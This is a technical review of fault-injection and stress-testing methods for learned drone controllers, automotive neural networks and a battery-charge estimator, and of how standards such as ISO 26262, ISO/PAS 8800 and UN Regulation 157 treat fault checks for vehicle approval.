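Testing motor faults and wind together matters because both can use up the same thrust reserve. To hold its position in wind of 8 m/s, the 27 g drone has to tilt and produce about 1.3 times its normal hovering thrust. A motor with a 36% loss can still produce 1.44 times its normal hovering thrust, so its reserve shrinks from 44% in still air to about 12% in that wind. Kim and colleagues tested the weak motor and Huang tested the wind, but neither result shows whether a controller can manage with a 12% reserve.

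*Learning-Oriented Fault-Tolerant Control for UAVs with Time-Varying Fault Estimation* (Wafi, 2026) combines motor and sensor faults in simulation. The controller estimates the faults explicitly. Wafi proves that the estimate converges to the true value if the fault is constant and there are no disturbances. For slowly changing faults and limited disturbances, he proves only that the error stays bounded. An intermittent loose connection causes a fault that is neither constant nor slowly changing, so it would be a good addition to the tests.

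In *Wind-Aware Reinforcement Learning Control of a Small Quadrotor*, Al Tasim and Sun (2026) trained a policy to fly a simulated 2.59 kg drone in mean winds of 3 to 12 m/s, then tested it at 13 to 15 m/s. The drone has noisy sensors and no wind gauge, so a neural network estimates the wind from the drone's motion. The policy then adds a correction to a conventional controller. The conventional controller flew the same routes with identical wind and sensor noise, which makes the comparison precise.

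In winds within the training range, the average position error was 0.68 m with the learned policy and 1.32 m without it. In stronger winds, it was 1.30 m with the policy and 5.19 m without it. The worst flight had an error of 3.8 m with the policy and 47 m without it. Al Tasim and Sun interpret these results as a gradual loss of accuracy rather than mastery of stronger wind, since the gap comes largely from how badly the conventional controller performs there. That controller has no integral term, the part of a PID controller that removes a steady offset, so constant wind always pushes the aircraft off course.

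The test also went less far beyond the training range than the stated wind speeds suggest, because the simulator limits the mean wind to 20 m/s. The stated speeds apply at a height of 10 m, and the wind is stronger higher up. In one example flight, 6 m/s at the reference height became 9.6 m/s at the drone. At the same ratio, 12 m/s would become 19.2 m/s, while 13, 14 and 15 m/s would all be limited to 20 m/s. The ratio may have been lower in other flights, but testers should still report the wind speed at the drone.

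### Searching for the most likely failure

Any drone will crash if the test wind is strong enough. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues argue in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) that this makes the failures more relevant, because a search that ignores probabilities may return absurd ones, such as another car swerving into one's lane at the last moment.

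The method also uses reinforcement learning, but here the program controls the wind instead of the drone. As *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation* (2021) explains, the program's score for each step is the logarithm of the disturbance's probability. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the most likely sequence of disturbances has the highest total. A run that ends without a failure gets a prohibitive penalty. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020), the penalty depends on how close the run came to a failure, which gives the search some guidance before it finds a failure.

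Suppose that the wind follows a normal distribution and is independent from one step to the next. A gust of *x* standard deviations then has a log-density of −*x*²/2, up to a constant. Over four steps, a drone might crash in either of two ways:

- four gusts of 2 standard deviations: 4 × (−2²/2) = −8
- one gust of 5 standard deviations and three calm steps: −5²/2 = −12.5

The first sequence is about 90 times (e^4.5) as likely. It is also harder to find by testing one gust at a time, because a drone that recovers from a single gust of 2 may not recover from four in a row.

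Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision with another aircraft. They searched simulated encounters of two and three aircraft for the most likely near-collisions and reported the results to the development team. They also searched for cases in which ACAS X failed and its predecessor, TCAS, didn't. Such cases are useful to engineers replacing a proven system, because the new system can perform better on average and still fail in new ways.

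The search treats the simulator as a black box, so it would also work with a learned controller. But like other guided searches, it doesn't give a failure rate. The most likely failure may be one of thousands, and their combined probability could be much higher than its own.

### Estimating a failure rate from harsher runs

Importance sampling does estimate the rate. Testers draw disturbances from harsher conditions than the drone would normally meet, so that failures are common, and then give each failure less weight according to how rare its conditions are in service:

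**failure rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ Iᵢ × f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)**

Here *n* is the number of runs, and *Iᵢ* is 1 if run *i* failed and 0 otherwise. The probability of that run's disturbances is *f(xᵢ)* in service and *q(xᵢ)* in the test.

In a hypothetical example, strong gusts occur in 0.1% of real flights, but testers include them in half of their 1,000 simulated flights. To correct for this, each flight with strong gusts gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. If 50 of them crash and no calm flight does, the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or one in 10,000. If the testers had instead simulated 1,000 flights with strong gusts at their real frequency, they would have had about a 90% chance of seeing no crashes.

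None of the 500 calm flights crashed, but each has a weight of 0.999/0.5, or almost 2, so a single crash among them would raise the estimate to about 21 in 10,000. By the 3/*n* rule, 500 flights without a crash give an upper limit of 0.6% on the crash rate in calm air, which is 60 times the estimate for all flights. Testing in harsher conditions therefore improves the estimate only for the failures that those conditions make more common.

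Lee and colleagues cite several published applications of importance sampling, including a 2018 study in which O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues estimated how often a simulated self-driving car would have an accident in motorway traffic. Lee and colleagues object that importance sampling, unlike their own method, doesn't use the step-by-step structure of a run. This matters when a failure requires a particular series of events, because random draws may never produce that series, even in harsh conditions.

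### When the assumed wind is wrong

Both methods depend on the assumed distribution of disturbances. Huang points out that the usual normal models of wind underestimate how often rare, large gusts occur. If the gusts in the four-step example instead follow a double-exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, extreme values are more common, and the log-density of a gust is −1.41 × |*x*|, up to a constant. The four moderate gusts then score −11.3 and the single large one −7.1. The large gust is now the more likely cause of failure, so a developer who had prepared the drone for a series of moderate gusts would have worked on the less likely one.

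Lee and colleagues assume that steps are independent, which is also doubtful. In Huang's detailed wind simulation, gusts near the ground persisted for about 3.6 seconds, or more than 100 steps of his controller. If four successive steps share the same gust, four readings of 2 standard deviations are one event with a log-density near −2, which is far more likely than the calculation suggested. The likelihood of motor faults is even harder to estimate. Kim and colleagues drew faults from a range they considered realistic, but they had no record of how often motors lose 10% or 20% of their speed.

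Testers who use importance sampling can check how much their assumption about wind matters without flying again, as long as their runs cover the relevant conditions. If strong gusts occur in 1% of real flights instead of 0.1%, the same 50 crashes give a crash rate of one in 1,000. Testers who use adaptive stress testing would have to repeat the search, because the most likely failure can change with the wind model.

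## A battery-charge estimator assessed under ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800

An electric car can't measure the charge left in its battery directly, so software estimates it from voltage, current and temperature. An estimate that is too low can lead to overcharging, which can overheat the battery. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) worked out how an independent assessor could judge a learned component under the safety standards for road vehicles, using a neural network that makes this estimate as their example. They held single bits of the network's inputs at 0 or 1, and some of these faults made the estimate badly wrong. Their design relies on a simple monitor to block dangerous estimates, but they left testing the monitor for later, so the campaign doesn't show whether the car would stay safe when the estimate is wrong.

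### Which standard covers what

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions caused by random hardware faults or mistakes in development. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the harm could occur, and how easily a driver could prevent it. These ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development and testing.

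ISO 26262 recommends fault injection to show that malfunctions won't violate the safety requirements, according to *Towards Formal Fault Injection for Safety Assessment of Automated Systems* (2023). For a single software unit, this can mean corrupting variables, code or processor registers, as Embitel's *fault injection testing of safety critical automotive software* explains. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (Abboush, Hatahet and Rausch, 2025) points to a later stage, when engineers integrate and test the whole system. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 4* (2018) covers that stage. According to ISO's summary, it does not address nominal performance, so it does not specify how accurate a network without faults has to be.

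ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, where nothing is broken, and requires acceptance criteria for the resulting risk. It applies where safety depends on a system that uses sensors to understand its surroundings, so Skoglund and colleagues leave it out of their assessment of the battery-charge estimator.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It also applies to some systems outside the scope of ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. According to ISO, it covers dangerous behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. Because AI has so many uses in cars, the document doesn't set detailed requirements for each one, so developers have to write an assurance argument, in effect a safety case for the AI, for their own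 project.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists some of the requirements for tests. Every test case for an AI component needs a pass/fail criterion, and developers must test components in the integrated system and, where possible, on their own. They must still meet ISO 26262 for random hardware faults.

*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a process that begins with the assurance argument and the safety requirements, before anyone collects data or trains a network. Those requirements need target error rates. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes engineers have already derived these rates for the AI component from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle, and that they have not done so for cars that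 drive themselves under limited conditions.

UL 4600 is a separate American standard for autonomous vehicles. In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) report that the standard explicitly addresses problems of neural networks, including deliberately misleading inputs and non-deterministic behaviour, and requires rigorous justification of safety claims. All four documents are standards or specifications, not the vehicle regulations that determine whether a car may be sold.

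One component can fall under two standards. In the battery estimator, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the trained network, while ISO 26262 covers the ordinary code that scales the sensor readings.

### A monitor that can block the estimate

Skoglund and colleagues place a simple monitor beside the network, a design also called a safety cage. The network estimates the battery's charge in normal operation. The monitor uses voltage and temperature, and can block an estimate that might lead to thermal runaway, in which a battery heats itself uncontrollably.

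This design lets engineers assign the strictest safety requirements to the monitor, which is simple enough to inspect and test by traditional methods. It works fully only if the monitor can intervene in every dangerous failure of the network. Otherwise, some safety requirements stay with the network, and the developer needs evidence about the network itself.

To decide which requirements stay there, Skoglund and colleagues treat the estimator as a kind of sensor and start from the sensor failures listed in ISO 26262. A signal can leave its valid range, have a constant offset, get stuck at a plausible value or oscillate. They assign each protective measure in the standard to the monitor or the network. The measures assigned to the network include showing that its output stays close to expected values when the inputs are disturbed. The injection campaign illustrates how to test this.

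### One stuck bit for a whole discharge

The network is a published design with LSTM cells, which carry information from one time step to the next. It reads 300 steps of voltage, current and temperature and produces one estimate of the charge as a percentage. Each estimate uses its own 300 steps, so an error in one estimate doesn't carry over to the next.

The inputs are 64-bit floating-point numbers scaled to between 0 and 1. In each run, the testers held one bit of one input at 0 or 1 throughout a battery discharge. They covered bits 3 to 64 of all three inputs, for a total of 62 × 3 × 2 = 372 runs. They left out the first two bits because the resulting numbers could be large enough to trigger an exception in the program. That justifies leaving out the second bit, but the first bit only sets the sign, and a negative reading would have been worth testing.

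Voltage faults caused the largest errors, followed by current and then temperature faults. Faults in the exponent bits (3 to 12) did far more damage than faults in the other bits, as they did in the image classifiers.

Skoglund and colleagues found that bits 3 to 10 were already 1 in every reading, so injections that held them at 1 had no effect. These injections account for 24 of the 372 runs, and those 24 runs are not evidence of robustness.

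The effect of bits 11 and 12 depends on the reading. Bit 11 is 1 and bit 12 is 0 for readings from 0.5 up to 1, and these values are swapped from 0.25 up to 0.5. A stuck bit can therefore have no effect for part of the discharge and then suddenly affect the estimate. With bit 11 of the voltage stuck at 1, the estimate was unaffected until the charge fell to about 44%.

Temperature faults degraded the charge estimates least, even though holding a high bit at 0 changed the temperature data more than the other inputs. That change was larger because the scaled temperature stayed close to 1 throughout. The network evidently gives temperature little weight, perhaps because the testers used a version trained on room-temperature data. A network trained for cold winters might rely on temperature more, which could change which input's faults matter least.

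### A stuck bit is different from a stuck sensor

Skoglund and colleagues justify their fault model partly by noting that ISO 26262 lists stuck signals among the failures of sensors. But they held bits in the scaled numbers, and a real sensor fault behaves differently. Abboush and colleagues describe sensor faults as changes to a healthy signal *h(t)*, which produce a faulty signal *f(t)*:

- stuck: f(t) = b, a constant
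- offset: f(t) = h(t) + b
- gain: f(t) = g × h(t)
- drift: f(t) = h(t) + d(t), where the error *d(t)* can grow over time

The difference is easiest to see with four invented voltage readings from a discharging battery, scaled in the same way:

| Fault | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Bit 12 stuck at 1 | 1.80 | 1.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
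| Bit 11 stuck at 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 1.20 |
| Bit 11 stuck at 0 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Bit 3 stuck at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensor stuck at its first reading | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Bits 11 and 12 act like a gain fault that appears and disappears as the voltage changes. Only bit 3 looks like a stuck sensor, one frozen at the bottom of its range.

These faults also differ in how easy they are to detect. When bit 11 or 12 is stuck at 1 and changes one of these readings, the result is above 1, which no healthy reading should be. If 0 stands for 2.8 volts and 1 for 4.2 volts, a reading of 1.6 would mean about 5 volts, and a simple range check would reject it. The frozen sensor is harder to detect because 0.90 is a normal reading. A monitor would have to detect that the reading doesn't change, or compare it with another measurement. Good results against stuck bits would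 therefore be weak evidence of robustness to frozen sensors.

### How wrong is too wrong?

The study reports how far each fault moved the estimates, but sets no error limit above which a run fails. A developer following ISO/PAS 8800 would need one, and it depends on the car, since a battery that stops charging well before it is full can tolerate a larger error than one that charges to the edge of its safe range.

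One of the two error measures is the root-mean-square error over the whole discharge, which can hide a large error that occurs only at low charge. If a fault shifts the estimate by 20 percentage points below 44% charge and has no effect above it, and the estimates are spread evenly over the discharge, the root-mean-square error is 20 × √0.44, or about 13 points. The study also plots the deviation of each estimate, which is more useful for safety because it shows where the large errors occur.

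Neither measure distinguishes an overestimate from an underestimate of the same size. Skoglund and colleagues regard underestimation as the dangerous error, because it can lead to overcharging and to the battery releasing gas into the passenger compartment. An estimate that is 20 points too high could leave the driver stranded, but wouldn't cause that hazard.

The testers also compared each estimate with the fault-free estimate instead of the true charge. This isolates the effect of the fault but leaves out the network's normal error. If the network reads five points too low without a fault and a fault lowers its estimate by another five, the charger receives an estimate that is ten points too low, but the comparison measures an error of only five.

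Overcharging happens while the battery is charging, but the campaign covers only discharge. Skoglund and colleagues expect the results to be illustrative for charging as well, and note that an estimate that is too low at the end of a discharge is still wrong when charging begins. Both points are reasonable, but the network was trained on only six discharge cycles. A direct test of the hazard would inject faults during charging and record whether the battery exceeded its safe voltage or temperature.

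### Measuring what a monitor catches

Fault injection traditionally tests whether a safety mechanism detects a fault and responds in time. Abboush and colleagues show the usual procedure on a test bench that connects a real vehicle control unit to a simulated car. One example requirement is that the car stay at least five metres behind the vehicle ahead when its speed data are uncertain. The testers record a fault-free run, corrupt the speed signal and check whether the car still meets the requirement. They use a language model to select which sensors to corrupt based on such requirements, and an engineer decides when to corrupt them.

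The standard summary of such results is diagnostic coverage. Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262* defines it as the share of a hardware element's failure rate that safety mechanisms detect or control. The definition refers to the failure rate, so each type of fault counts according to how often it occurs. Here is an invented example for a voltage sensor:

| Sensor fault | Failures per billion hours | Share caught by the monitor | Failures caught |
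|---|---|---|---|
| Reading out of range | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| Reading stuck at a plausible value | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Constant offset | 10 | 20% | 2 |
| Total | 100 | | 77 |

The coverage is 77%, and 23 failures per billion hours get past the monitor. If the testers injected equal numbers of each fault and counted the detections, they would get a coverage of 57%. The third column comes from the injections, but the second has to come from reliability data, as in the hazard-rate formula.

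The number of injections also limits how much coverage a team can claim. By the 3/*n* rule, the team needs about 300 representative injections without a miss to show that the monitor misses at most 1% of stuck readings. Coverage does not measure false alarms. A monitor that blocked every estimate would have perfect coverage but make the car unusable, so the team also has to count how often the monitor blocks a good estimate in fault-free runs.

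According to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026), coverage often determines whether a design reaches its required integrity level, but injecting every possible fault into a complex automotive chip is impractical. The paper proposes a learning program that picks the injections expected to improve coverage most for the effort they take. As with other guided searches, the results would not directly give the coverage in service.

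*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) argues that a monitor can provide the necessary coverage even when an AI component fails without warning. The battery design uses its monitor this way, and the argument is plausible for failures that a simple rule can recognise. But the monitor shares its voltage and temperature inputs with the network. If the voltage sensor freezes, both receive the same wrong value, and voltage faults did the most damage in the campaign.

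If the monitor reads the original voltage and the testers corrupt only the scaled copy, the monitor still has correct data and may do well in the test. To test a sensor fault, they would have to corrupt the signal before it splits. A second voltage measurement would help protect against this kind of fault, and comparing redundant inputs is one of the measures in ISO 26262.

### Three detectors and a vote

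Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2024) did test a protective design, in a CARLA campaign reported in *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety through N-version Machine Learning Systems*. They gave a simulated car up to three YOLOv5 object detectors of different sizes. A voter accepts an object if two of the three detectors give it the same label and their boxes largely overlap. If only two detectors are running, both must agree.

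The team damaged a copy of each detector by replacing randomly chosen weights with values between −100 and 300. They then drove the same route ten times with each combination of healthy and damaged detectors. Adding up similar combinations gives:

| Detectors running | Damaged | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| One | None | 0 of 30 |
| One | One | 27 of 30 |
| Two | None | 0 of 10 |
| Two | One | 13 of 20 |
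| Two | Two | 9 of 10 |
| Three | None | 0 of 10 |
| Three | One | 0 of 20 |
| Three | Two | 12 of 20 |
| Three | Three | 8 of 10 |

With three detectors, the two undamaged ones outvoted the damaged one, and the car never crashed. With two damaged detectors, the car crashed in fewer runs than with a single damaged detector, and its first collision came later.

In the two-detector case, the car crashed in 13 of 20 runs even though one detector was still healthy. When the detectors disagreed, the voter passed on no output, and the car, which had started close behind another vehicle, kept its speed and acceleration. This prevented a wrong output, but the car's response to the missing output was dangerous. Similarly, if the battery monitor blocks the estimate, the charger has to stop or switch to a safe backup, and a test of the monitor should include that response.

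The 20 collision-free runs used only two different damaged detectors, so they tested two faults ten times each. This makes them weaker evidence than 20 independent runs, which would still be compatible with a collision rate of up to 14%. Even if the two faults had been drawn at random from all possible faults, two collision-free results would be compatible with up to 78% of faults being dangerous.

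Wen and colleagues also assume that the voter never fails, and acknowledge that they tested one short route and didn't measure the computing overhead. All three detectors receive the same camera image. Voting should help when a fault damages one network, but it won't help if fog causes all three to miss a pedestrian.

### A safety argument for a stop-sign detector

The example by Hawkins, published by the British Standards Institution, goes further towards a complete argument. It covers a network that detects stop signs for a self-driving car in the UK. The example starts from an acceptable number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles and derives requirements for the network by analysing the car's braking and decision-making. These include a requirement that the network detect a stop sign in 95% of the images taken within 80 m of it and place it within 1.2 m of its true position, as well as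 a limit on false detections.

Hawkins combines these into one score, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90. The network has to reach it in specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, darkness, and obscured or damaged signs. In the example, these ranges are broad levels, such as "low" or "high" fog.

A short safety argument based on the example could look like this:

- Claim: the network detects stop signs reliably enough for the car to stop safely.
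- Operating conditions: UK roads, within the specified ranges of weather, light and sign condition.
- Campaign evidence: on altered verification images, the selected network keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.
- Supporting evidence: people outside the development team prepared the verification images and added difficult combinations, such as fog with an obscured sign in low light.

The evidence has a clear pass/fail rule, which the battery campaign lacked. An assessor should still question how it supports the claim:

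| Doubt | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| The score may hide signs that the network never detects | Results for each sign over complete approaches |
| The training images come from Germany and a different camera | Tests on UK roads with the car's own camera |
| The haze is artificial and its level has no stated unit | Tests in real fog with measured visibility |
| The result covers haze only up to 0.5 | A limit on fog in the operating conditions, and tests of the function that enforces it |
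| Some combinations of conditions may have too few images | A count of real and artificial images for each combination |
| The example excludes hardware faults | Injection on the car's computer, with fault rates and tested safety mechanisms |

The first doubt concerns the requirement as well as the test. At 50 km/h, a car covers the last 80 m before a stop sign in just under six seconds. A camera that takes 30 images a second records about 170 in that time, and the requirement allows the network to miss the sign in eight or nine of them. Those misses are harmless if they are scattered. But a network that always detects 19 out of 20 signs and never detects the other one also succeeds in 95% of images, and the car could drive past one stop sign in 20.

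Testing whole approaches would settle this, but it takes a lot of driving. Suppose a car meets 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles and is allowed to miss one per 100,000 miles, or one in 5,000 signs. By the 3/*n* rule, the team would need 15,000 approaches without a miss, which is 300,000 miles of ordinary driving. They could drive fewer miles by seeking out stop signs, as long as they kept finding different ones.

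The German images are a smaller problem for stop signs than for most other signs, because the two countries use a very similar design. But the signs usually stand on the other side of the road, and the surroundings differ. Hawkins accepts the different camera because it has the same resolution and comparable performance. A short comparison of both cameras on the same road would easily test whether their performance is comparable.

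The fog test is meant to show that the network spots stop signs at least as well as a competent human driver. The haze result, an mAP of 0.90, isn't enough to show this because it doesn't compare the network with human drivers. A fair comparison would show people and the network the same signs at the same visibility. If the network does worse than people above a certain density of fog, the manufacturer can exclude such fog from the operating conditions, which Hawkins mentions as a possible outcome. As with heavy rain, the car then has to detect the fog reliably, and the network's own detections won't necessarily reveal it, since a missed sign looks the same as no sign.

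The example needs artificial images because the original collection is too small to cover every combination of conditions. The listed levels allow 1,728 combinations of weather, light and sign condition. The collection has about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign, or roughly 1,200 per type. At that average, there is less than one image of a stop sign per combination. Some combinations are impossible or very rare, but for many of the rest the evidence will depend on how realistic the fog models and the generated rain are.

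Hawkins assumes that another part of the safety case deals with hardware faults. This division follows the standards, but it can leave a gap between them. A damaged weight may hardly affect detection of a stop sign in clear weather, yet lower the network's confidence enough that it misses the same sign in haze. An assessor could ask for a test that injects weight faults while the network processes hazy images.

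## Faults injected for the approval of automated vehicles

In many countries, a manufacturer can't sell a new type of car until a government authority has approved it. For cars that keep their own lane and speed on motorways, the authority applies the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). The authority must check how the car reacts to a fault in at least one unit, such as a sensor or a computer. Most of the other evidence about faults comes from the manufacturer, and the authority mainly judges whether it is convincing. Injecting a fault can show that a safety analysis doesn't match the car, but even ten such tests show very little about how often faults would cause hazards.

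R157 came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to a United Nations treaty record (2020). The original version limited the system to 60 km/h. The 2023 version allows up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The driver must stay belted in the seat and be available to take over.

### What the manufacturer has to document

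The manufacturer lists every unit of the system and every input it uses, with the input's working range and its effect on the car's behaviour. It also describes its safety concept, meaning the design measures, such as a backup system, that keep the car safe with and without faults. An analysis has to support this concept, working both from possible hazards down to the design and from the design up to possible hazards. Failure mode and effects analysis, the method behind FADE's fault models, is one of the techniques suggested in R157.

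The manufacturer must document the warning given to the driver or others for each failure, and present its validation plans and results with acceptance criteria. These results could include a large injection campaign, but R157 doesn't require one. The regulation requires "reasonable coverage" of scenarios and sets no number of runs.

The authority keeps the formal description of the system. The manufacturer keeps the detailed analysis, which is confidential, but inspectors can read it on site.

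### What the car has to do

The required response depends on how serious the failure is:

| Failure | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure of the lane-keeping system | One sensor fails | Takeover request, then a stop if the driver doesn't respond |
| Severe failure of the lane-keeping system | A control unit fails | The car may begin to stop immediately |
| Severe failure of the vehicle | The brakes or power supply fail | The car may begin to stop immediately |

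A takeover request consists of a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and it has to become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, stopping with its hazard lights on. After an ordinary failure, this manoeuvre can't begin until ten seconds after the request, and the car should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s².

A faulty car that holds 130 km/h until the manoeuvre begins therefore travels 361 m in the ten seconds and another 163 m while braking. Its remaining sensors have to be good enough to avoid a collision for about 19 seconds, over more than half a kilometre. The system may slow down during the request, which would shorten the distance.

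Once the system detects a failure, R157 requires it to ask the driver to take over immediately. The regulation also requires continuous self-checks, but it sets no time limit for detecting a failure. If a dirty sensor goes undetected for a minute, a car at 130 km/h travels more than 2 km before the system asks the driver to take over.

### One failed sensor, from the analysis to the test track

Suppose that a car relies on a forward radar for the detection range of at least 150 m that R157 requires at 130 km/h. Following the regulation, the manufacturer considers what would happen if the radar failed, and finds that the range would shorten and the car might brake too late for a stationary vehicle. The manufacturer also starts from the hazard of hitting a stationary vehicle and traces its possible causes, which should include the same radar failure.

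The safety concept must then describe how the car detects the loss and responds. A single sensor failure counts as severe only if another influence also makes the system unsafe, so the planned response is a takeover request. The manufacturer must show that the camera and the other sensors are sufficient until the driver takes over or the car stops.

The authority reviews this argument and may choose the radar for its fault check. The technical service, a testing organisation that works for the authority, unplugs the radar while the car is driving itself on a test track. The testers check that the takeover request appears, leave it unanswered and observe the stop. They also check that the system can't be switched on again while the fault is present. They then compare the results with the manufacturer's hazard analysis.

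An unplugged radar is easy to detect because its signal disappears, but a radar covered in slush may keep sending data that look like an empty road. R157 allows testers to imitate the second fault too, by feeding in the signals that a faulty unit would produce. However, they can choose to test only the unplugged radar, and a car that passes that test may still fail when a sensor is blocked.

### What one check can show

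One correct response is very weak statistical evidence. Even if the authority had chosen the fault and driving situation at random, one test without a failure would be compatible with a failure probability of up to 95%, at the 95% confidence level. Ten such tests would lower this limit to 26%. FADE staged 250 faults on a real vehicle, and its results still had wide margins of error for each type of fault.

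The comparison is a little unfair to the authority, because its check has a different purpose, which is to test whether the manufacturer's description is accurate. The authority can aim the check at a point that looked doubtful during the audit, and it can run more tests than the minimum. On the track, it must also verify the takeover request after a failure and the minimum-risk manoeuvre, although a single staged fault could cover all three.

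R157 does not allow the authority to include simultaneous failures of several units in the fault check. This would be reasonable if double failures were extremely rare, but their rate depends on how quickly the car detects the first failure. Suppose that two sensors each fail independently 10^-5 times an hour. If a failed sensor goes undetected for an hour, double failures occur about 2 × 10^-10 times an hour. If it goes undetected for 100 hours, the rate rises to 2 × 10^-8. A common cause, such as sleet, can make a double failure far more likely.

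The restriction covers only unit failures, so it doesn't prevent the authority from combining one failure with a disturbance. Unplugging the radar in rain or low sun would be a harder and more informative test than unplugging it on a clear day.

R157 covers functional insufficiencies as well as faults, with a separate requirement for perception mistakes that occur without a failure. A single "perception malfunction", such as a missed vehicle, should not cause a hazardous event, and the manufacturer has to demonstrate the design strategies that prevent this. Here too, the regulation does not specify how much testing is required.

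### When no driver can take over

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles on predefined routes or areas, and automated parking. These vehicles have no driver to take over, so the automated system must evaluate whether it can still drive. If a failure means it can't, it must bring the vehicle to a safe stop. After a minor fault, it may continue if it does so safely. A remote operator may assist but not drive.

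The EU regulation's fault check, as published in 2022, uses nearly the same wording as R157, except that it sets no minimum number of units to test and doesn't prohibit simultaneous failures. However, the results form refers to verification "under single failure", so testing several failures at once would be unusual. The European Commission has since amended the regulation, and the current consolidated version dates from March 2026.

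The 2022 text also requires manufacturers to demonstrate "adequate robustness" of perception against faulty sensor data and bad weather, but it does not define "adequate". It suggests a limit for the whole vehicle of 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation, which manufacturers may replace with another criterion that they can justify.

We can use that limit to estimate how many runs a fault campaign might need. Suppose that a sensor fault occurs 10^-5 times an hour and the manufacturer allots it 1% of the limit, or 10^-9 deaths an hour. Then at most one such fault in 10,000 may lead to a death. By the 3/*n* rule, the manufacturer would need 30,000 representative runs without a fatal outcome. That is too many for a test track, so most of the runs would have to be simulated.

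The EU regulation allows simulation, but not as the only evidence for approval. The manufacturer has to define what the simulator is valid for and compare the simulated results with physical tests. The comparison should include faults that were harmless in simulation, which FADE's tests on a real vehicle left out. The manufacturer also has to describe the uncertainty of its results, and that description would be a natural place to give the number of runs and the confidence interval.

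A vehicle that stops can still fail under these rules, because the tests must also confirm that it doesn't disrupt traffic, for instance by blocking the lane with too many minimum-risk manoeuvres.

### The rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted two documents that set worldwide rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The first is UN Regulation No. 185, on vehicle approval, which covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. The second is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries can use as a basis for national rules.

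The new UN regulation does not take effect on adoption. R157 entered into force about seven months after its adoption in June 2020, and with the same interval the new regulation would take effect around January 2027.

The new rules require a safety case and a safety management system (the manufacturer's procedures for controlling risk from design to the end of the vehicle's life). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the global document as requiring virtual, track and real-world tests, then monitoring once the vehicles enter service. According to S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems*, testing methods, including simulation, must be credible. None of these summaries specifies how many faults to inject. Under a safety-case approach, the manufacturer would normally have to justify that number, and an assessor could reject it as too small.

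In March 2026, a co-chair of the group that drafted the rules told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). This makes the quality of the audit more important. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but called them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

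### Learned components in the approval rules

R157 and the 2022 EU regulation share a clause on machine learning, which requires the manufacturer to document how it processes the data if the system uses continuous learning algorithms. The clause does not cover a network that stays fixed after training, and the computer running such a network gets the same fault check as any other electronic unit.

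The check simulates an internal failure through the unit's output, so testers don't have to change a weight inside the network. They could instead delete a vehicle from the object list, much as Nascimento and colleagues did. However, they would need to know which wrong outputs a damaged network produces, and only a fault injection campaign inside the network can show this. If they only cut the computer's output, they test a crash of the computer but not silent data corruption.

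Under R157, the manufacturer must report every modification of an approved vehicle type, and the authority may accept it without further tests if harmful effects are unlikely. With conventional software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects. Retraining a network can change every weight at once, so repeating the original injection campaign on the new network and comparing the results would be a better basis for the decision.

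Both texts require assessors to know ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, but neither lists expertise in machine learning. They also predate ISO/PAS 8800. A separate risk management framework for automotive AI is still in preparation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that one draft section identifies nine common practices.

### Audits or published campaigns

Inspectors auditing a manufacturer can examine evidence that no outside campaign can obtain, including component failure rates and the signals inside the car. They can also check whether the company investigates incidents and updates its vehicles. An independent laboratory could buy the car and cover its sensors, but it would struggle to corrupt the planner's input or find out a chip's failure rate.

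Spot checks also give the manufacturer a reason to be careful, since it doesn't know which claims the authority will test. That reason is stronger when there are more checks. Suppose the manufacturer has documented the response to 100 faults and ten of the descriptions are wrong. One random check has a 10% chance of finding an error, and ten checks have a 67% chance. An experienced assessor who knows where to look will do better than random checks, but one check is still very few.

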